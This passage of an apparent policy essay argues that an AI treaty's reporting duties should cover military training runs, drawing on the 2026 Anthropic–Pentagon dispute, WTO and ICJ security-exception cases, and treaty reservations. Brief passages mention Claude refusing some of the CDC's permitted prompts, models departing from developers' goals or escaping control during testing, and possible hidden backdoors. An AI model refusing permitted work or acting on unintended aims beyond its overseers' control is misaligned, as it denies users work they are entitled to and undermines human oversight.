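The first version of this example is close to how the US military came to use Claude, a general-purpose model that the American company Anthropic sells to the public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

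Anthropic relaxed its terms for these customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

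On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military procurement, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

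The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which led to two court cases with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of the first statute, which concerns sabotage and subversion by adversaries. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

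On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second, broader statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the majority held that this could amount to manipulating the product even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required deliberate subversion and deceit, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

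On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the second designation remained in place. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

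When the Pentagon removed Claude, it turned to other commercial models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by 10 September. Military users were by then trying newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, called relying on a single model a mistake and wanted several. So a treaty that covered commercial training runs would cover the development of models that now do classified military work, even if it exempted all military use.

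The court record also shows that a developer can see little of how its model is used after delivery. Anthropic's limits on use were purely contractual. The company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Foreign inspectors would probably find it even harder than the developer to check how a military uses a model, which is a practical reason to place a treaty's duties at the training stage.

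The dispute is only indirect evidence of what governments would accept in a treaty, because the limits on use that the Pentagon resisted were set by a supplier. Hegseth objected to any supplier holding a veto over his department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to one that "reserves control over lawful military uses". If the United States ratified a treaty that banned some use of AI and gave the treaty effect in American law, that use would be unlawful, so an "all lawful uses" clause would not permit it.

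The dispute suggests that the Pentagon would resist outside control over training, since Michael's memorandum justifying the designation warned that Anthropic could change how its model behaves. The Pentagon might raise the same objection to an international body that could order changes to a military model. A body that only received notice of training runs would interfere much less, and the dispute was not about that kind of reporting.

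### Hazards that arise before deployment

The main argument for covering military development is that some hazards begin before anyone deploys the model. Training produces a set of parameters, called weights, and anyone who steals a usable copy gains the model's abilities, whatever its developers meant it for. The model may also have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, before testers find them. Developers may also lose control of a model during testing or internal use if it acts on aims they did not intend. Lin's order lists among its undisputed facts that language models can depart from their developers' goals, and that the risk grows when models act with little supervision.

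These hazards exist whatever the model's purpose. The Pentagon came close to making this argument in its own defence. Michael's memorandum described Claude as a black box that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and the government later conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, raised the same concern at the appeal hearing in May, saying "The model is unpredictable." Axios noted in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) that this opacity is not unique to Anthropic. A defence ministry that trains its own model no longer has to trust a supplier, but the model is still unpredictable.

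A military purpose can increase some of the hazards of developing a model and reduce others. A military developer may train a model specifically to attack computer networks, or remove refusals that a civilian version would keep. But armed forces have long experience of guarding secrets, and a model on an isolated network has fewer ways to reach the outside world. These differences might justify different precautions at a military site, but not an exemption from all duties.

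Defenders of a military carve-out can reply that some of the gravest harms from military AI arise only in use. A model in training cannot mistake an ambulance for a rocket launcher and cause a strike on it. Such an error depends on the camera, the weather, the operators' rules and how long they have to check. Anthropic's objections were largely about use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that using it for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

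Safeguards can also be wrong for the setting where a model is used. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped adapt it. A rule about training could not anticipate every setting. Nor would a report filed before a training run prevent a mistaken strike months later. Military commanders and experts in the law of war are also better placed than a frontier AI body to write rules on targeting.

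All this supports a use-based carve-out, perhaps a broad one, with targeting left to the law of war and the separate talks on military AI. It gives no reason to exempt the training run. A clause that kept the two apart might read: *This treaty does not govern how a party's armed forces use a finished model. It applies to the training and testing of every model above the threshold, whoever trains it and for whatever purpose, and to the use of any model to develop another.*

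The final words of that clause would cover a ministry that uses one model to design the next. Defence ministries would still have to reveal that their large training runs exist. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, they would also have to hand over the training code and data, which few would do without protection for their secrets.

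## Security exceptions that states judge for themselves

A defence ministry might accept a duty to report its training runs if its government could withhold any report that would endanger the country. A self-judging clause lets that government decide, wholly or partly, which reports those are. The usual model is GATT's Article XXI, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered since it opened in 1995.

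Disputes about such clauses raise three questions that governments often treat as one: whether a tribunal may hear the case, which of the clause's conditions it may test, and how strictly it may test them. A tribunal can have full power to hear a case but be able to test almost nothing in it.

### Article XXI(b), phrase by phrase

Article XXI(b) of the GATT lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations".

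Most of the argument is about how much the words "which it considers" let a government decide for itself. On the narrowest reading, the government judges only whether its action is necessary. On a wider reading, it also judges what its essential security interests are. On the widest, it also decides whether there is an emergency, which leaves no condition for anyone else to review. The words "it determines" in Option B of the Council of Europe's 2023 draft would have led to the same argument.

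In trade law, "necessary" is usually a strict test. A country that restricts imports to protect public health may have to show that no reasonably available alternative would protect health as well with less damage to trade. In Article XXI, the words "which it considers" let the government make that comparison itself.

"Essential security interests" are narrower than security interests in general. The first WTO panel to interpret the article took the phrase to mean protecting a state's territory and people from external threats, and maintaining law and public order at home.

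Wars and emergencies end, but a country with an army always has a military establishment to supply, so the exception for military supplies can also apply in peacetime. It covers goods that reach the military "directly or indirectly". Armies buy boots, fuel and computer chips, so a broad reading could exempt a great deal of ordinary trade. The decided cases have depended on the emergency clause, and nobody knows how broadly a panel would interpret the exception for military supplies.

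### Why Russia won

In January 2016 Russia stopped lorries and trains carrying goods from Ukraine to Kazakhstan from crossing its border with Ukraine. They had to travel through Belarus instead and pass designated control points with identification seals and registration cards. In July Russia banned the transit of some of these goods altogether. GATT guarantees freedom of transit, and Ukraine complained to the WTO that September.

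*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel report, records that Russia did not defend its measures under the transit rules. Russia argued that Article XXI left everything to its own judgment, so the panel could only note that Russia had invoked the article. The United States, a third party, agreed that the panel should make no findings. It first wrote that the panel lacked authority to review the matter, but later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction and called the dispute "non-justiciable" on the grounds that no legal criteria exist for judging what a country considers essential to its security.

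Australia, Brazil, China and the European Union thought the panel could review at least part of Russia's claim. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) records that China also urged "extreme caution" and referred to each member's "sole discretion" over its own security interests. China's position still differed from that of the United States, which may matter to anyone negotiating an AI treaty with both countries.

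The panel held that it could hear the case, since the WTO's dispute rules make no special provision for Article XXI. It then rejected the widest reading of "which it considers", under which a government would also decide whether the listed circumstances exist. The panel reasoned that the circumstances are listed to limit a government's discretion, which they could not do on that reading. Whether there is an emergency, and whether a measure was taken during it, are questions of fact that a panel can decide.

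The drafting history supported this reading, which was awkward for the United States because American officials wrote the original text in 1947. The panel drew on Kenneth Vandevelde's study of their internal papers. The War Department's representative wanted each country to have independent power to interpret the exception. Others on the delegation feared that governments would abuse it, and one thought it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to provide such an escape. The delegation voted against the War Department's position. In the negotiations that followed, an American delegate explained that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun".

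The panel concluded that an emergency in international relations generally means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they give rise to military or public-order interests. Russia did not directly say which emergency it meant. It described a hypothetical country with unrest near its neighbour's border, refugees and sanctions, and said it had done so to avoid disclosing information. It then pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's trade reports that discussed the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found that enough to identify the situation. It was satisfied that there was an emergency because a UN General Assembly resolution had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions. It declined to consider who had caused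 the emergency.

The panel reviewed Russia's remaining claims much less strictly. A government may generally define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel a trade interest as a security interest. It must also describe the interest well enough to show it is genuine, and the further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more the government must explain. Finally, the measure must be at least a plausible way to protect that interest. If it is, the government alone decides whether the measure was necessary.

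Russia met the test easily. The panel called its account of its security interests "minimally satisfactory" and found that restrictions on traffic across an insecure border were not so remote from the conflict as to be implausible as security measures. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for a trade agreement with the EU, but the panel replied that the agreement was itself closely connected to the breakdown in relations.

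Neither side appealed, and the United States complained that the panel had made Russia's case for it. The complaint has some force, because Russia explained little and won only because the facts it would not state were already established in newspapers and UN resolutions. A tribunal would have no such public record of a secret training programme. The panel also refused to ask who caused the emergency, which is troubling for an AI treaty because a state could provoke a crisis and then rely on it to stop reporting.

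### Governments that lost, and appeals that nobody can hear

The next case concerned television piracy. Saudi Arabia and several neighbours cut off relations with Qatar in June 2017. According to a summary from the Washington International Trade Association (WITA), a Saudi company then used a Qatari company's sports broadcasts, and the Qatari company could not hire Saudi lawyers to sue. Saudi Arabia relied on the security exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which has the same relevant wording as GATT's.

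The panel in the WTO's *Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) applied the plausibility test from the Russian case and found that Saudi Arabia passed it on one measure but failed it on another. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and, as the Saudi Gazette reported, that Saudi Arabia was seeking to protect its people from terrorism and extremism. It found that cutting off contact with Qataris could plausibly serve that aim, even if doing so left the broadcaster without lawyers. But declining to prosecute the pirates could not, because it had no apparent connection with isolating Qatar and also hurt rights holders from other countries.

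The United States failed at an earlier step. In 2018 it imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security, and it maintained throughout the dispute that Article XXI was self-judging. According to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), it did not argue until its closing statements that it had acted during an emergency, which it said was a worldwide glut of steel-making capacity. In December 2022 the panel in China's case did not accept that the glut was an emergency within the meaning of Article XXI. The panel's report, published by the WTO (2022), recommended that the United States bring the duties into line with GATT. Third World Network reported the same outcome in parallel cases from Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye.

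These panels appear to have required a graver emergency than the Russian panel had. Kobayashi (小林), in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a Japanese commentary on China's case, explains that the situation had to be at least comparable to war in gravity. Another panel that month considered an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China", introduced after Beijing tightened its control of the territory. The panel looked for a near-breakdown in relations and found that tensions had not reached that point, since the two sides still dealt with each other in many fields.

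None of these defeats changed anything at the WTO, and only the report that Russia won has formal standing. A losing party can appeal to the Appellate Body, and members cannot adopt a panel's report until the appeal is over. The Appellate Body has been unable to take new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its judges. Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, when nobody was available to hear the case (antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020). The United States appealed against the steel and Hong Kong reports in January 2023, which put the steel disputes on hold indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*.

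In March 2026 the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions. Each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances was present, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. Russia had taken the same position in the transit case.

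The 2026 proposal's section on security does not mention a remedy that the Biden administration had offered. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) compares the proposal with an American paper of December 2024, which also called for self-judging exceptions but offered injured countries another remedy, the "non-violation" claim. Such a claim concedes that a measure is lawful but seeks compensation or a rebalancing of trade for the benefits it took away. An American delegate had suggested something similar in 1947.

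An authoritative interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the WTO's members, and it has not been adopted. Ministers met in Cameroon that March but produced few results, and the American ambassador blamed the members for failing to deliver "key outcomes" (Barloon, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting*). An October meeting also ended without decisions on reform (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). On 24 November the United States refused for the 102nd time to let members start filling the Appellate Body, although 132 members backed the proposal (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*). Members have also begun to discuss making panel reports final, so that a member could no longer escape a ruling by appealing it.

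### What other courts have done with a few different words

The International Court of Justice addressed the issue long before the WTO did. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it considered a friendship treaty between the two countries with an exception for measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests. The Court reasoned that because this clause, unlike GATT's, did not contain the words "which it considers", the Court could decide whether a measure was necessary. It found that neither mining Nicaragua's ports nor imposing a trade embargo had been necessary. It took the same approach in 2003 to American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. The WTO panel in the Russian case did not follow either judgment because the clauses before the Court lacked GATT's wording.

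*Djibouti v. France* (2008) is closer to an AI reporting rule, because it was about information. Djibouti used a treaty on mutual help in criminal cases to ask France for the file on the death of a French judge, Bernard Borrel. The treaty allowed a state to refuse if it considered that handing over material was likely to harm its security or other essential interests. France refused, and the file turned out to contain material from its intelligence services. The Court held that it could still review whether France had acted in good faith, and found that France's reason fell within the clause. But France lost on another point, because a separate article required a state to give reasons for any refusal and France had sent Djibouti none.

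France had to give reasons for withholding the file, even though the decision to withhold it was largely its own. That seems a useful precedent for training runs.

When a treaty leaves the question of necessity entirely to tribunals, their rulings can conflict, as the investment claims against Argentina show. When its economy collapsed in 2001 and 2002, Argentina abandoned the peso's fixed rate against the dollar and froze the charges of foreign-owned utilities. American investors sued under a treaty that permitted measures "necessary" for public order or essential security. The tribunals agreed that the clause was not self-judging but disagreed about whether it protected Argentina. The *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals rejected Argentina's defence. The *LG&E* tribunal excused Argentina from liability for a period of about seventeen months, and the *Continental Casualty* tribunal accepted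 most of its case. Review committees later annulled the *Sempra* award and much of the *Enron* award.

Part of the problem was that the tribunals used different tests. The *CMS* tribunal in effect applied the strict conditions for necessity in general international law, asking whether Argentina had any other way to respond to the crisis and whether it had contributed to it. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal used a more lenient test from trade law, weighing the measures against the available alternatives. The treaty did not specify which test to use. An AI treaty that uses the word "necessary" without specifying a test risks the same confusion.

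India's satellite cases concerned a decision with both security and civilian purposes. In 2011 the government cancelled a contract giving a company called Devas the use of satellite capacity and radio spectrum. It wanted the spectrum for its armed forces, but also for railways and other public services. Mauritian investors sued under a treaty with an exception for action "directed to" essential security. In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016) a majority of the tribunal attributed 60 per cent of the spectrum to military and paramilitary needs, which the exception covered, and 40 per cent to other uses, for which India was liable. A German investor sued over the same cancellation under a treaty whose exception required the action to be "necessary", and India's security defence failed.

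A tribunal cannot divide a training run that serves two purposes the way it can divide a band of radio spectrum. It would have to decide which purpose takes priority, or apply the exception to particular pieces of information.

Some treaties avoid all of this by instructing the tribunal. The trade agreement between the United States and Peru puts the instruction mentioned earlier in a footnote that covers both investment and state-to-state proceedings. The exception itself lists no circumstances, so a tribunal may still hear the case but can check only whether the government has invoked the clause. The footnote also suggests that negotiators who want to rule out review know how to say so, which weakens the American claim that GATT's shorter wording already rules it out.

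### Should governments judge for themselves?

The strongest argument for self-judging clauses is that no government will let judges decide whether its country survives. The American paper of 2026 calls litigation over essential security "futile", because no ruling will persuade a member to withdraw a measure it thinks it needs. The United States, for example, refused to take part in the main phase of the Nicaragua case and kept its steel duties after losing at the WTO. A government that expects to disobey a court on some subject has reason not to give the court power over it, and may stay out of a treaty that requires it to do so.

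Judges are also limited in how well they can assess security claims, because they seldom see intelligence reports, and a mistake could be grave. A government that believes a rival is about to deploy an AI system able to disable its air defences will not wait for a tribunal to weigh the alternatives.

Self-judging clauses need not lead to constant abuse. The WTO panel in the Russian case surveyed earlier practice and found that most governments that relied on the emergency clause did so during armed conflict or acute crisis. This may be weak evidence of how governments would behave now, because until 1989 a government could block the creation of a GATT panel to judge it. The restraint was therefore diplomatic, and it has weakened since. Some uses of the clause were odd even then. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a survey of the field, includes Sweden's 1975 import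 quota on shoes, which Sweden defended by arguing that it needed a domestic footwear industry in case of war.

A Dutch delegate foresaw this in 1947, when he asked whether his country could call the absence of peace treaties an emergency and protect its farmers until the treaties were concluded. He admitted that the example was far-fetched, but it is not much more far-fetched than the case of the shoes.

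Retaliation is the other danger. Türkiye treated the American steel duties as safeguards, a form of temporary protection to which other members may respond in kind, and imposed duties of its own. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) explains that a WTO panel ruled against Türkiye in December 2023. The panel held that the United States had acted under Article XXI, so its duties were not safeguards and Türkiye had no right to respond in that way. This ruling can be reconciled with those of 2022, although the news article describes them as conflicting. The earlier panel in China's case also found that the United States had acted under Article XXI, but that it had failed to meet that provision's conditions. The practical result was still strange, because the United States kept its duties after losing in 2022, while Türkiye lost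 for retaliating against them.

If one government withheld a report under an AI treaty on security grounds, the natural retaliation would be to stop reporting too. Its rival could more honestly say that it considers secrecy necessary, and a third government could then cite them both. Reporting could therefore stop even if every government acted in good faith. Compensation would help less than it does in trade, where an injured country can raise a tariff of equal value, because no payment can replace a warning that a state missed.

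The argument that rulings on security exceptions are futile is also weaker for a reporting rule than for a tariff. If a government ignores a ruling that it had no grounds for secrecy, the other parties still learn the tribunal's view and can adjust their own precautions, so even an unenforced ruling has some value in a treaty meant to provide warning.

### Three exceptions to the reporting rule

Suppose a defence ministry in a country at peace trains a codebreaking model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a secret site, and its government files no report. A rival notices the site's power lines and cooling equipment in satellite pictures and brings a complaint, which the treaty empowers a tribunal to hear. The result depends on which of these exceptions the drafters chose.

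| Exception | What can the tribunal test? | How strictly? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully self-judging:** *A party may withhold any report when it considers this necessary for its essential security. A tribunal shall accept its decision.* | Only whether the government has invoked the clause | No review of its reasons | The run stays secret |
| **Listed circumstances:** *A party may withhold a report when it considers this necessary for its essential security, in time of war or other emergency in international relations.* | Whether there is an emergency, whether the run falls within it, and whether secrecy is connected with it | Fully on the emergency and the timing; for good faith and plausibility on the rest | The government must report |
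| **Objective necessity:** *A party may withhold a report so far as this is necessary for its essential security.* | Every condition | Fully, unless the tribunal chooses to defer | The government probably has to disclose the run but not all its details |

The fully self-judging version gives the rival almost no protection. If the drafters left out its second sentence, a tribunal could ask whether the government had acted in good faith, as the Court did with France. But codebreaking is so clearly a security interest that the government would pass that test. The clause would work much like a scope exclusion, except that the government would have to invoke it once somebody complained.

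Under the second version the ministry loses because the country is at peace. Its government would no doubt argue that rivalry over AI is itself an emergency. The Russian panel's phrase about "heightened tension or crisis" gives that argument some support, although the steel and Hong Kong panels would probably have rejected it. The government could also point to its military operations abroad. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* suggested in 2019 that any of the military operations the United States was then conducting around the world would count as an emergency. If so, a country with forces always in action somewhere could meet that condition permanently, and would need only a plausible link between the operation and the model. That link would be easier to show for codebreaking than it was for steel. Drafters could close this gap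 by requiring a serious threat to the party itself, and by making each claim of emergency expire unless the party renewed it. Judges could review such claims, as human rights courts already do.

The other items on the list matter just as much. If drafters adapted GATT's military supplies clause to cover "AI systems for a military establishment", the ministry's run would qualify even in peacetime, and the emergency condition would be irrelevant. Copying GATT's separate clause on information would be worse, because that clause has no list.

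Under the objective version, a tribunal would decide whether the government could have disclosed some information and still protected its secrets. The government could probably justify withholding the training data, which might show which codes it was attacking. Hiding the run's existence and size would be harder to justify, especially from a technical body bound to confidentiality. This version gives the best result on paper, but it requires the government to prove its case with evidence it may refuse to produce, before a tribunal whose approach, judging by the Argentine cases, nobody can predict. A major military power is less likely to sign this version than either of the other two.

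Delay weakens both forms of review. Ukraine waited more than thirty months from its complaint to the panel's report. A large training run takes months, so a tribunal working at that pace would rule after the ministry had finished the model, used it and quite possibly replaced it. A treaty body would need to decide such complaints in weeks.

A state can complain only if it knows what another state has done. Ukrainian exporters knew at once that Russia had stopped their lorries, but the rival in this example found out by chance, from a satellite picture. The WTO's services agreement, which Weiler and colleagues set beside GATT's text, partly addresses this problem by requiring members to inform a council "to the fullest extent possible" when they take security measures and when they end them. GATT members made a similar commitment in their 1982 decision, but Ukraine pointed out that Russia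 had notified none of its transit measures under it. An AI treaty could make notice a condition of the exception, so that a government that gave no notice could not rely on the exception afterwards. In the notice, the government would state that it was withholding a report and on what ground, which would reveal little more than the existence of a large run.

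## Reservations, understandings and treaties that forbid them

A defence ministry that fails to win a security exception in the negotiations gets another chance when its government joins the treaty. The government can then attach a reservation exempting its armed forces, usually without a vote by the other states. The rules on whether such a reservation is valid grew out of the International Court of Justice's 1951 advisory opinion on reservations to the Genocide Convention.

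### Why one objection no longer keeps a state out

Under the traditional rule, a reservation was valid only if every other party accepted it, so a single objection could keep the reserving state out of the treaty. The rule came into question when the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to join the 1948 Genocide Convention but rejected Article IX, which lets the International Court of Justice settle disputes between parties. Some other states objected to their reservations, and the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether a state could be a party while keeping a reservation that some parties opposed.

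In its *Advisory Opinion Concerning Reservations to the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (1951), the International Court of Justice held by seven votes to five that a state could be a party to the Genocide Convention even if some parties objected to its reservation, provided that the reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The majority reasoned that the convention was purely humanitarian and that its drafters wanted as many members as possible, so an objection to a minor reservation should not shut a state out. But the majority also reasoned that the drafters could not have meant to sacrifice the convention's object to gain more members.

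The Court left each party to judge a reservation's compatibility for itself, so one government could regard a state as a party while another did not. The Court admitted that this was a real disadvantage and noted that an article on reservations would have prevented it. *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Guerrero, Sir Arnold McNair, Read, Hsu Mo* disagreed with the majority's test but pointed out that negotiators can write their own limits on reservations into a treaty.

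Part of the Court's reasoning applies poorly to an AI treaty. The Court stressed that parties to the Genocide Convention gain no individual advantage from it and share only a common interest. Under an AI treaty, a government that reports its training runs gives up secrets and expects its rivals to do the same, so one party's reservation changes the bargain for all the others.

Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties turned the compatibility test into a general rule. Article 19 bars a reservation if the treaty prohibits it, if the treaty allows only specified reservations that do not include it, or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Articles 20 and 21 cover acceptance, objections and their effects, and Article 22 covers withdrawal. Article 23 sets out the procedure, including the rule that a state that makes a reservation on signing must confirm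 it on ratifying.

These articles put the objecting state in a weak position. A state that objected to a rival's military reservation could either accept the missing military reports or refuse treaty relations and lose its claim to the rival's civilian reports as well.

Article 20 gives the other parties more control over reservations in two situations that might matter for AI. Every party must accept a reservation if only a few states negotiated the treaty and each joined on the basis that all of them would apply it in full. A treaty between the United States, China and a handful of others might qualify. If the treaty founds an international organisation, the organisation's competent body must accept the reservation. This rule could well apply to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would create a new technical body.

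The Vienna Convention does not clearly settle what happens to a reservation that fails the test. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, took up the subject in the 1990s because the existing rules left important matters "in the dark". The French jurist Alain Pellet, who led the work, says that the result runs to 630 pages and that the position of a state whose reservation fails was among the most debated issues.

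The International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) is not binding, but tribunals and governments have no fuller account of the rules. Under the Guide, an impermissible reservation has no legal effect, whether other states object to it or accept it. The treaty then binds the reserving state in full, unless that state has shown that it would not have joined without the reservation. It may say so at any time. A government whose military reservation was impermissible could therefore either start reporting its military runs or declare that the treaty did not bind it.

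### When an understanding is really a reservation

Governments often attach statements to treaties and call them understandings or declarations. In an understanding, a state tells the other parties how it reads a provision, without claiming to change it. The International Law Commission classifies a statement by the legal effect the state intends, whatever the state calls it. Its guidelines would classify some likely statements about the duty to report "every AI training run" above the threshold as follows.

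- *"Training run" means a computation that changes a model's parameters, and not the use of a finished model.* This is an understanding. It clarifies a term, and the same reading would apply to everybody's runs.
- *"Training run" does not include runs for our armed forces.* This is a reservation, whatever the state calls it, because the ordinary meaning of the rule includes those runs.
- *We join only on condition that "training run" excludes fine-tuning.* The reading may be reasonable, but the state has made its membership depend on it, so the rules on reservations apply.
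- *We will report military runs to a committee of our own parliament, which gives equivalent assurance.* This is also a reservation. The Guide treats a promise to meet a duty by some other, supposedly equivalent means as an attempt to change it.
- *Our science ministry will file the reports.* This is neither, since it concerns only the state's internal arrangements.

States have reason to call a statement an understanding rather than a reservation. Sir Humphrey Waldock, an expert consultant quoted in an International Law Commission report, warned that governments usually made such declarations to avoid becoming "enmeshed in the network of the law on reservations". A state can also normally issue an understanding at any time, but it must make a reservation by the time it joins the treaty.

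Silence counts as acceptance of a reservation after twelve months, but not as approval of an understanding. A government that receives a reservation presented as an understanding therefore does best to call it a reservation and object within the twelve months. Otherwise it may have accepted a reservation it mistook for a comment, although it can still argue that the reservation was never permissible.

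When a treaty bans reservations, states are more tempted to present a reservation as some other kind of statement. The Guide gives the state the benefit of the doubt in such cases and presumes that its statement is not a reservation, unless the statement would in fact exclude or modify a duty.

### How a ban on gas became a promise not to use it first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had 146 states as parties in April 2025, prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war, but has never prohibited making or stockpiling the weapons. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that its wording limited even the ban on use in two ways. The parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", so the ban did not protect a state outside the Protocol, a colony or a rebel force. The Protocol also worked like a contract, so if one side in a war used gas, its opponent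 could respond with gas.

Many governments attached reservations when they joined the Geneva Protocol. These typically declared that the Protocol bound the state only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any state whose armed forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules. The clause about allies may go further than the Protocol's text, since it would let a state use gas against a country that had never used it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, concludes that the reservations and the Protocol's contractual character together made it a no-first-use agreement.

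A promise not to strike first still has value, but it gives every army a reason to keep a stockpile for retaliation, which an opponent cannot easily tell from one kept for attack.

Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Biological Weapons (Rule 73)*, counted 37 states that had reserved the right to retaliate, 17 of which had withdrawn their reservations. These figures date from the 2005 edition of their study for the International Committee of the Red Cross. The number of withdrawals has probably grown since then, because Zanders wrote in 2025 that most parties had withdrawn theirs. The UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024) calls on the remaining states to withdraw their reservations. In December 2024, 181 states voted for it, none voted against and two abstained.

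Many of these withdrawals came only after stricter treaties had made the reservations useless. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck counted 20 states that still had a reservation. Of these, 18 had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so they had kept a right to retaliate with weapons they were prohibited from even possessing. Parties to that convention and to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 undertake "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaties prohibit, whatever their enemies do. Zanders attributes the withdrawals to a wish to avoid contradicting the two conventions.

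A state might attach a retaliation reservation to the AI reporting rule, under which it would stop reporting its military training runs if another party concealed one. This would probably be less stable than the gas weapons reservation it is modeled on. A gas attack leaves casualties and contaminated ground, while a concealed training run may leave only a suspicion and some satellite pictures of cooling equipment. One false accusation could then end military reporting between two countries, with neither sure who had cheated. Drafters who wanted to allow this kind of response could require the treaty's technical body to confirm the breach first.

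### How American law got round the Chemical Weapons Convention

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried to prevent this from happening again. Article XXII prohibits reservations to the convention's articles. It allows reservations to the annexes, which contain most of the detailed inspection rules, only if they are compatible with the convention's object and purpose.

The United States Senate, whose consent a president needs to ratify a treaty, approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition required the President to inform the other parties that the Senate reserved the right to attach reservations "notwithstanding Article XXII". In the Senate's view, the American constitution gave it that power and diplomats could not negotiate it away. Another condition required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United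 States under the convention would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.

The United States included the rule on samples in its instrument of ratification and described it as a condition relating to the annex on verification. This was careful drafting, since Article XXII leaves some room for reservations to annexes. The condition may still be incompatible with the convention's purpose, because testing in a foreign laboratory lets other countries trust a result without trusting the inspected country.

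Congress went further in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The Act repeats the ban on sending samples abroad and also lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention gives states no such right. The President's power works much like a fully self-judging clause, except that the other parties never agreed to it.

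If the United States had declared this power as a condition of joining, it would have been a reservation to the convention's articles and therefore void. Because the power is in a domestic statute, the ban on reservations does not apply to it. The statute does not change the country's duties to other states, since no state can use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. If a president used the power, the inspectors would be kept out and the United States would be in breach of the convention, even though the officials who turned them away would be obeying American law.

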